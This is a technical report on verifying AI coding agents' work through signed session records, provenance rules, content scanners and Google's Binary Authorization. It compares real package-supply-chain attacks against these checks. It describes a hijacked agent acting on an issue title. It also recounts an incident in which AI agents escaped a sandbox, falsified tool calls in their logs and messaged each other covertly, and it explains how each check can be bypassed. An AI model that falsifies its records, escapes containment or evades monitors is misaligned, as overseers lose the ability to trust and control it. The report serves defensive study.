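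They write that existing tools can sign and evaluate a statement, but that none links an agent's session to the commit it affected. Copilot's log link already does this for one agent. Their format could cover any agent, and the digests would show whether someone had changed a log after the signing, which a link alone can't do.

The link to the commit can break, though, because developers often rewrite their local history before merging, which gives the same work a new commit identifier. Kainan and Hershman recommend tying the evidence to the commit that finally reaches the main branch. But a gate that runs before the merge needs evidence before that commit exists, so a company that rewrites commits when it merges them would have to check again at deployment.

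The paper reports no results from real use, and its example is invented. Nobody has shown how often such a gate would block a legitimate change, or whether it would have stopped any real attack.

### A valid signature on a false record

Kainan and Hershman say plainly that a valid signature shows neither that the statement includes every relevant fact nor that its claims are true.

Their example illustrates this. The session takes place on April 8, 2026, but the log names a version of the model dated July 1. The agent reports a finished feature, but the digest logged for `rate_limit.py` after the agent wrote it is that of an empty file. These values are surely placeholders, but a signature over them would still be valid, and a gate that only compared the model's name with an approved list would detect neither problem.

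How complete the record is depends on where the recorder sits. It can receive events from the harness's hooks, read the harness's transcript, or act as a proxy that model and tool calls pass through. Each method captures only what reaches it. If a developer runs a second agent that the company doesn't know about, the evidence won't include its sessions, and the statement will look the same as if they had never happened.

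The reliability of the record depends on who can write to it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. An independent review of the incident found falsified tool calls in some of the agents' transcripts. A transcript that the agent can write or edit is therefore weak evidence of what the agent did. Kainan and Hershman require the log store and the signing key to be out of reach of any tool the agent can call.

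This is easier to arrange for an agent in the cloud, where the operator can put the recorder on a different machine. An agent on a developer's laptop may have the same access to files as the developer, including the files that configure its own harness. Malware can have that access too. The TanStack worm, for example, changed Claude Code's settings on the computers it infected. A company can reduce the risk by sending each event to a separate server immediately, so that later tampering on the laptop can't change the stored records. However, this doesn't ensure that the events a compromised laptop sends are accurate.

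Even a protected log mixes observations with the agent's own account. Tool calls and their results are observations if the recorder captures each separately. The agent's stated reasoning and final summary are its own account, and an agent that misbehaved on purpose would have reason to make that account look innocent.

### What an authentic record is allowed to prove

A true and complete record can still be weak evidence for the conclusion someone draws from it. Koch's examples are a correct test result attached to the wrong commit and a signed approval for an earlier version of the code.

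Koch's solution is to decide in advance what each source of evidence can establish. Let properties(*e*) be the things that a piece of evidence *e* claims to show, and let Cap(*s*) be the things that a source *s* has the standing to show. A gate then trusts only the overlap:

trusted(*e*) = properties(*e*) ∩ Cap(source(*e*))

In the strict version, the gate rejects any item of evidence offered for a property that its source can't establish. The gate accepts a claim if passing evidence covers every property the claim requires and no evidence contradicts it. The evidence must also concern the exact commit and the current policy. Under these rules, a test run can't establish that a person with authority approved a change, and an AI review can't count as review by an independent organization. Koch has tested the rules on prepared scenarios but not in production.

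In the rate-limiting example, the statement lists a reviewer, so a gate that required one would let the change through. But the reviewer is Ada, who is also the owner and gave the agent the task. Under the proposal's rules for this kind of work, the owner and reviewer are always the same person. A company that wants a second person to review the change would have to require that the two names differ. It should also take the approval from the service that hosts the code, which records which account gave it, rather than from the statement the agent's recorder wrote.

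### Google's single route to production

Google has enforced a rule of this kind for years, although for software in general and not for agents. It announced Binary Authorization for Borg in December 2019 as a way to reduce the risk from insiders (Google, 2019). The check controls which software may run on Borg, the system that runs Google's own services.

According to *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, Google keeps most of its source code in one central repository, where at least one engineer other than the author must approve each change. An isolated build system turns the code into a program and signs a record of the sources, dependencies and settings it used. By default, each service's policy requires that the code and its configuration come from the official repository and that Google can trace the program back to readable source. Changes to the policy also require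 review.

When someone tries to start a program, Borg checks it against the policy before issuing the cryptographic credentials the program needs to communicate with other services. If the program doesn't comply, Borg doesn't start it, even if the person who asked is otherwise authorized. A second process checks running programs at least once a day and alerts the owners of any that no longer comply.

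The rule limits what anyone can do alone, whether they mean harm, have lost control of their account or were given too much access by mistake. An AI agent with an employee's permissions would face the same limits. Google says the system helps reduce insider risk, but its description gives no figures on how many attacks it has stopped.

In an emergency, a developer can override the check by giving a reason. The system then logs the reason with a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Services without access to sensitive data can have looser policies. Google often doesn't have the same control over changes that outside developers make to the open-source code it imports, so a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils could enter through the approved process.

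The description also predates most agent-written code. Kainan and Hershman cite a statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that by April 2026 AI generated 75% of the company's new code and engineers approved it. Google's description doesn't specify who counts as the author of such a change. If it's the engineer who gave the agent its task, a second engineer must approve the change, but if it's the agent, the first engineer could perhaps approve the change alone, which would make the rule much less useful.

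### Why a public registry cannot do the same

Google can enforce this route because it controls the repository, the build system, the machines that run the result and the working rules of the people involved. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, write that when one team controls the path to production, it can set and enforce policies for everyone. Google also had an easier start than most companies because most of its teams already shared tools and reviewed each other's code.

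Google first ran the check in a mode that only reported violations, and found that its staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually enforces the policy almost from the start. Lees and Chuvakin describe enforcement across teams with different tools as a huge challenge, even within one organization.

A registry such as npm controls only the upload. Publishers choose their own repositories and build platforms, and many maintain a package alone, so a rule requiring a second reviewer would exclude them. The registry could require a signed record of every agent session, but the publisher would run the recorder and hold the signing key. A company can trust its own recorder because it decides where the recorder runs, but an attacker who publishes a package could sign a log of a session that never took place. Genuine provenance from an attacker's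 own repository has the same problem. Honest publishers may also not want to reveal their prompts.

A company that already checks software before deployment could also require session evidence. For open-source packages, that evidence could more realistically come from an agent provider that runs the agent itself, keeps the log and signs the commit, as GitHub does with Copilot. Users would then trust GitHub's account of the session instead of the publisher's.

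### What would count as an anomaly

An agent's records would allow new kinds of provenance anomaly. The table applies four of them to Ada's change.

| Anomaly | In the rate-limiting example | Honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown model | The log names a model that isn't on the company's list | The harness switched to a backup model |
| Missing session | The commit contains a file that no logged session wrote | Ada wrote it by hand |
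| Unusual tool | The agent contacts an unfamiliar server | The task needed documentation from there |
| Absent approval | Nobody approved this version of the commit | Ada corrected a typing error after the approval |

An unknown model is the easiest to check for but probably raises the most false alarms. The proposed format has optional fields for the model the user requested and the model that answered. The two can differ for innocent reasons. For example, Claude Code can switch to a backup model if the first is overloaded. Models also change every few months, so a rule that required an exact version would raise an alarm at each update, much as exact checks of the signing identity do when a release tag changes. When an organization restricts which models Claude Code can use, each entry on its list can permit only the named version or later versions of the same model too.

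A missing session record is informative only if every change needs one. If the gate requires evidence only for changes labelled as an agent's, anyone can avoid it by removing the label. The alternative is to require either a session record or a developer's statement that no agent took part, but a dishonest developer could sign a false statement. A gate could also compare the digest of each committed file with the digest logged after the agent wrote it. A mismatch shows that the file changed afterwards, but this check would raise many alarms wherever developers tidy up an agent's work. Kainan and Hershman leave records for individual lines of code to future work.

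Unusual tool use is the most promising sign of a hijacked agent. A log showing Cline's issue-sorting agent installing a package because of an issue's title would have looked odd compared with logs of its other sessions. The signal is weaker for a general coding agent, which may legitimately install a package in one session and query a database in the next.

But a gate on commits would not have protected Cline, since that attack needed no commit. Someone would have had to monitor the session as it ran or block the installation. Kainan and Hershman's design does neither, and they list real-time protection as future work.

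An approved model using its normal tools on an assigned task can write a subtle flaw of its own accord without producing any of these anomalies. The only remaining option is to read the log itself, which is a form of content review. Kainan and Hershman suggest having an AI model do this but report no error rates for it. Such a model would have the same weaknesses as AI code reviewers. A hijacked agent's log also contains the attacker's text, which might mislead the model reading it as it misled the agent.

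The records may be more useful after an attack than before one. Suppose a company learns that an MCP server its agents used was malicious. It could search the logs for that server, find the signed statements that cite those logs, and list the commits to examine. This search doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what is unusual, but it would miss every session that the recorder didn't capture. The tool list in the signed statement and each tool's version are optional, so a company that wants to search by version would have to require both from the start.

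## The cases compared, and what carries over to AI agents

Nobody has published results from using agent session records to stop an attack, so most of the evidence about agents has to come from attacks on ordinary packages. The table compares ten groups of malicious releases. Its last column gives the time from publication to the first known alert or report, not to removal.

| Releases | Route of compromise | State of the provenance | What the content showed | First known signal | Time to detection |
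|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cline 2.3.0 | Stolen token, probably through a hijacked AI agent | Missing; unclear whether earlier stable releases had it | One new install script | Changed publisher, missing provenance and install script together | 14 minutes |
| axios 1.14.1, 0.30.4 | Maintainer's computer and account | Missing; clearly unusual only for 1.14.1 | One new, unused dependency | Scan of that dependency | 16 minutes *before* 1.14.1 |
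| Ultralytics 8.3.41, 8.3.42 | Poisoned build cache | Valid and normal | Code that was not in the source | A user's account blocked for mining | 2 hours 55 minutes |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45, 8.3.46 | Old stolen token | Missing | Malicious code that ran on import | Unknown | Over 2 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7, 1.82.8 | Stolen token | Missing, as in every earlier release | Code that stole credentials | An overloaded computer | 1 hour 19 minutes |
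| TanStack, 84 versions | Poisoned build cache | Valid and normal | 2.3 MB of scrambled code | Content scans | Within 6 minutes |
| Red Hat, 96 versions | Stolen GitHub account | Valid, but from an odd branch | A main file over 500 times its usual size | Not reported | Not reported |
| openapi-react-query-codegen, ten versions | A comment that started the release workflow | Valid, but probably from a branch instead of a tag | 6 MB of added code | A researcher's report | 18 minutes |
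| dforge-mcp 0.2.21 | Maintainer's account | Valid and from `main`, after a change to the workflow | Malware that ran when the server started | Not reported | Not reported |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0 | Trusted maintainer | Valid signature, but the archive differed from the repository | A payload hidden in test files | Slow logins | 33 days |

The Cline case is the only one in which missing provenance contributed to the first known alert. In the axios case, it was supporting evidence. Sharma (2026) writes in *Behind the Scenes* that StepSecurity's automated analysis listed six suspicious signs in axios, including the lost attestation, the unused dependency, a missing changelog entry and version numbers that didn't match.

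Alerts that came within minutes mostly relied on content. The three attacks that people noticed through side effects took between one hour and 33 days to detect. This comparison favors scanners, though, because their vendors reported the fastest times, and attacks that nobody noticed aren't in the table.

### How the predictions held up

The cases broadly support the prediction in the background section that provenance checks become less useful as the harmful act gets closer to an agent's normal work.

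As predicted, no directly uploaded release carried the project's usual provenance. But this prediction applied only to packages that were already expected to have provenance, and most attacked packages were not. Santos-Grueiro found earlier evidence for only 17.5% of them. The prediction that the packages would contain conventional malware that stood out against the previous version was less accurate. The Cline and axios packages contained no malware of their own. In each, the attacker had only added a line to `package.json`.

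Malware released through an official workflow had provenance listing the expected repository and workflow file, again as predicted, but the prediction that reviewers might stop it before the merge was too optimistic. Nobody merged the malicious code at Ultralytics or TanStack, the Red Hat attacker used branches that needed no review, and the dforge-mcp attacker pushed straight to `main`. Requiring review on the main branch protects the source code, but it protects users only if every release must come from that code.

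Cline is the only case that probably involved a hijacked agent, but it provides little evidence about code that agents write, because the agent didn't write any of the release. It does fit the prediction that a hijacking can end in a direct upload with a stolen token.

XZ Utils is the closest match for an agent's own misconduct. The prediction that there would be no anomaly was slightly too pessimistic, because Jia Tan's archive contained a script that wasn't in the repository. An agent that can only propose commits would not leave that mismatch.

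### What a provenance rule adds to a scanner

A calculation with assumed rates shows how the two checks might work together. Suppose a registry receives 100,000 releases, of which 20 are malicious. A scanner catches 90% of the malicious releases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A provenance rule catches 12% and wrongly flags 0.1%. Suppose also that the two checks flag releases independently of each other, both among the malicious releases and among the harmless ones.

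| Releases flagged by | Malicious | Harmless | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| The provenance rule | 2.4 | 100 | 2.3% |
| At least one check | 18.24 | 1,099 | 1.6% |
| Both checks | 2.16 | 1 | 68% |

The fractions are averages over many such batches. Adding the rule finds only 0.24 more malicious releases and raises 99 more false alarms. The rule is much more useful for deciding which of the scanner's 1,018 alerts to read first. About three of them also have a provenance alert, and about two of those three are malicious. Someone who read three of the scanner's alerts at random would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding any malware.

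The reason is that an alert multiplies the odds that a release is malicious by the ratio of the two rates:

odds after the alert = odds before × (share of malicious releases flagged ÷ share of harmless releases flagged)

For the provenance rule, the ratio is 12% ÷ 0.1%, or 120. The scanner's ratio is 90, so a provenance alert is slightly stronger evidence than a scanner alert. But passing the provenance rule is weak evidence of safety, because it multiplies the odds that a release is malicious by 88% ÷ 99.9%, lowering them by only about 12%. A registry could use the rule to move some releases to the front of the queue, but it shouldn't remove releases from the queue because their provenance is normal, since about 16 of the 18 malicious releases that the scanner caught would have no provenance alert.

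### How realistic the rates are

The assumed rates are close to measured ones, but those measurements come from different groups of packages.

- **Malicious releases:** *DONAPI* reports 148 malicious packages among 420,395 on npm in one month, or 35 per 100,000. The true number could be higher, since the count includes only what its scanner caught. Montaruli and colleagues found over 200 per 100,000 releases on PyPI.
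- **The scanner:** Guo and colleagues found that IntelGuard caught 93.8% of malicious packages and wrongly flagged 108 of 7,288 harmless ones, or 1.5%. On live PyPI releases, Montaruli and colleagues' scanner caught 83% with a false-alarm limit of 1%. The assumed scanner is therefore somewhat optimistic.
- **The rule's catches:** The 12% is Santos-Grueiro's upper bound for malicious versions of established packages. The rule can't catch a new package that imitates a popular one, because a new package has no history.
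- **The rule's false alarms:** pnpm's rule blocked 83 of 18,225 stable npm releases in Santos-Grueiro's samples, or 0.46%. One package accounted for 66 of them, and the other 17 come to just under 0.1%.

The last difference matters because, with a false-alarm rate of 0.46%, only about 32% of the joint alerts would be real, instead of 68%. A single project with irregular habits would therefore cut that share by about half, though it would still be far higher than the scanner's 1.8%.

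Attackers could also adapt by adding evidence. Santos-Grueiro judged that this could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past pnpm's rule. If attackers in the example evaded the rule at the same rate, its 2.4 catches would fall to about 0.3.

### If the errors are not independent

Two checks can make the same mistakes. Guo and colleagues' results for GuardDog and IntelGuard imply that both scanners wrongly flagged about 29 of the same harmless packages. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about three. Both also missed the same 2.6% of the malware, compared with an expected 0.6% if their errors had been independent.

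A scanner and a provenance rule probably overlap less, because only the scanner examines the code. They could still overlap if, for example, a maintainer publishes by hand from a laptop, since the release might lack the usual attestation and also include stray files that look suspicious. Nobody has measured how often this happens, so the table shows several possibilities.

| Assumption | Malicious, flagged by both | Harmless, flagged by both | Share of joint alerts that are real | Malicious releases only the rule finds |
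|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 2.16 | 1 | 68% | 0.24 |
| Shared false alarms 11 times as common, as with the two scanners | 2.16 | 11 | 16% | 0.24 |
| The scanner also flags every harmless release that the rule flags | 2.16 | 100 | 2% | 0.24 |
| The rule catches only malware that the scanner catches | 2.4 | 1 | 71% | 0 |
| The rule catches both malicious releases that the scanner misses | 0.4 | 1 | 29% | 2 |

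The rule can add at most two catches, because the scanner misses only two. Its value for ranking alerts is less certain and depends mainly on how many false alarms the two checks share. A registry could measure this by running both checks on a few months of past releases and counting the harmless ones that both flag.

The cases support different conclusions about shared detections. At Cline the content was ambiguous, and the missing provenance could have settled whether it was malicious. The content at TanStack was obviously malicious even though its provenance was normal.

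### Why one organization might see fewer false alarms

Volunteer maintainers change computers, accounts and habits. An organization that runs AI agents can require them all to release through one workflow, so a release by any other route should be rarer and more suspicious. This is an inference, since nobody has measured false alarms among agents that publish for one organization.

Some of Santos-Grueiro's results support it. After the study removed alerts with routine explanations, such as a new release tag or a separate version line, 321 remained. Of these, 217 came from a publisher that was new to the package, often because one person's account had replaced another's. Agents that all release through the same workflow should cause few such alerts. The study also looked at 26 Rust packages with trusted publishing, which published only 3 of 519 releases with a token after adopting it. But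 18 of the 26 had set the registry to refuse tokens, so the low number is partly due to enforcement rather than people choosing to keep to one route.

LiteLLM is a counterexample because it adopted attestations after its March attack but then published many legitimate releases without them. The replayed rule flagged 56 of these within 90 days. An organization that moves its agents to a new release system could cause a similar burst of alerts, so it should finish the move before it starts refusing releases.

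A single route would also let the rule catch more attacks. The rule's catch rate is roughly the share of attacks that leave the approved route, multiplied by the share of those for which an expectation exists. On npm, the second share is low because most packages have no provenance. An organization can raise it to nearly 100% by requiring provenance for everything. If half of the attacks on its packages left the approved route, the rule would catch about half of all attacks on those packages, instead of 12%.

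### When the agent uses the approved route

The first number may be much lower for agents. Someone who steals an agent's token may upload directly, but someone who hijacks an agent with permission to release has no reason to leave the approved route, and neither does an agent that acts badly on its own. In Santos-Grueiro's data, pnpm's rule flagged none of the 119 malicious versions that came through a project's own trusted publisher.

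Signed commits don't solve this problem either. SafeDep found that the Red Hat malware could use stolen credentials to commit through GitHub's own interface, which made its commits appear as verified.

Agents sometimes leave their approved route. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026, and according to Kainan and Hershman, OpenAI attributed this partly to the models persisting at tasks that looked impossible. An agent whose release keeps failing might similarly look for another way to publish, and a provenance rule could catch that. But about 1,200 agents in that incident exchanged forbidden messages through an internal package repository. The repository was part of the company's normal infrastructure, so a check based only on whether the agents were using a familiar service would not have flagged them.

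The results from public registries carry over to agents only under certain conditions:

- **One route:** Every legitimate release goes through the same workflow, and the registry refuses all others. Otherwise a release from elsewhere may be honest.
- **No control over the route:** The agent can't edit the release workflow, branch rules or publisher settings. The dforge-mcp attacker needed only a few changes to a workflow file to make it publish malware.
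- **A separate build:** The release job doesn't load files that the agent's workspace can alter. A shared cache broke this separation at TanStack and probably at Cline.
- **Protected records:** The agent can't write to its own session log or use the signing key. Independent investigators of the July incident found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, according to Kainan and Hershman.

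Even when all four hold, the evidence for some conclusions is much better than for others.

| Conclusion about agents | Status | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A no-downgrade rule can stop direct uploads with an agent's stolen token | Measured in a replay of attacks on ordinary packages | The rule flags 17 of 41 malicious releases, all from packages with earlier evidence |
| The rule raises fewer false alarms inside one organization | Inferred | Few token uploads after 26 Rust packages adopted trusted publishing |
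| Provenance looks normal when a hijacked agent uses the approved workflow | Inferred, though it follows from what provenance records | 119 malicious versions from trusted publishers, none flagged |
| A provenance alert makes a scanner alert much more credible | Calculated from assumed rates | No direct test |
| AI reviewers catch deliberate flaws in agents' code | Measured on prepared attacks | 86% to 91% of memory bugs in one study, but 16% to 22% of attacks reviewed as a long series in another |
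| Session logs expose hijacked agents | Untested | A proposal with an invented example |

### Should provenance come first?

A provenance check doesn't require judging what code is for, and persuasive text in the code can't change the result. An organization can therefore use it to refuse a release outright, as Google does with programs that don't meet its policy. Provenance can also connect a package to the source that someone reviewed, so that the review applies to the package. A strict provenance rule forces attackers to go through the official workflow, where the project can require an approval.

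These are good reasons to run the provenance check early, but not to trust whatever passes, since an attacker inside the approved workflow passes too. For agents with permission to release code, the provenance check should come first only to block releases made outside that workflow.

### Should content come first?

Every case in the comparison table included something that content review could detect. Content review works even when a package has no history, and it is the only check that applies to an agent's own misconduct. Ultralytics 8.3.41 had normal provenance, but when Jandali and colleagues ran the function that creates a model, they recorded six serious behaviors that were absent from the previous version.

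But such a test covers only the code it runs, and importing the package alone revealed none of these behaviors. Malware can also change its behavior when tested. According to SafeDep, the Red Hat malware checked for security products and turned off some of its behavior in certain environments. A content check can therefore miss code that is harmful elsewhere, and in the worked example it also raises 1,000 false alarms.

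A content verdict also has to stay attached to the code it describes. Jandali and colleagues sign their verdict as an attestation that names the program and its exact dependencies, and a separate checker lets the program run only if the verdict is valid and clean. This enforcement relies on the same signing tools as provenance.

### Or delay and limited permissions?

Both checks depend on recognizing something suspicious, but delays and restricted permissions do not. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 reconstructed malicious releases, compared with 17 for pnpm's rule. Limiting what packages may do can also help. Red Hat removes install scripts from packages before it deploys them to its cloud console, so the malware's install script would not have run there even if a console release had included the malware. After it was attacked, Cline said that any future automation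 of this kind would be read-only and have no shell access. An agent with those limits could still have followed instructions in a malicious issue title, but it could not have installed the attacker's package.

However, a delay helps only if somebody finds the problem in the meantime. Scanners and researchers watch public packages, but nobody outside a company watches its private code. Waiting a day before deploying an agent's internal change would therefore do little unless the company used that day to examine it. The 36 of 41 figure probably doesn't carry over to such code. Delay also conflicts with urgent fixes. Sharma recounts that at a public call after the axios attack, someone asked how to weigh a cooldown against a critical security update that might itself be compromised.

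Permissions carry over better if the limits are outside the agent's reach. Kainan and Hershman point out that hooks and lists of allowed tools usually sit inside the harness, which a compromised agent may be able to influence. The OpenAI models that escaped in July were supposed to have no internet access. Firm limits also make an agent less useful. A company can stop an agent from merging or publishing anything, but someone still has to decide whether the agent's code is safe before the company uses it.
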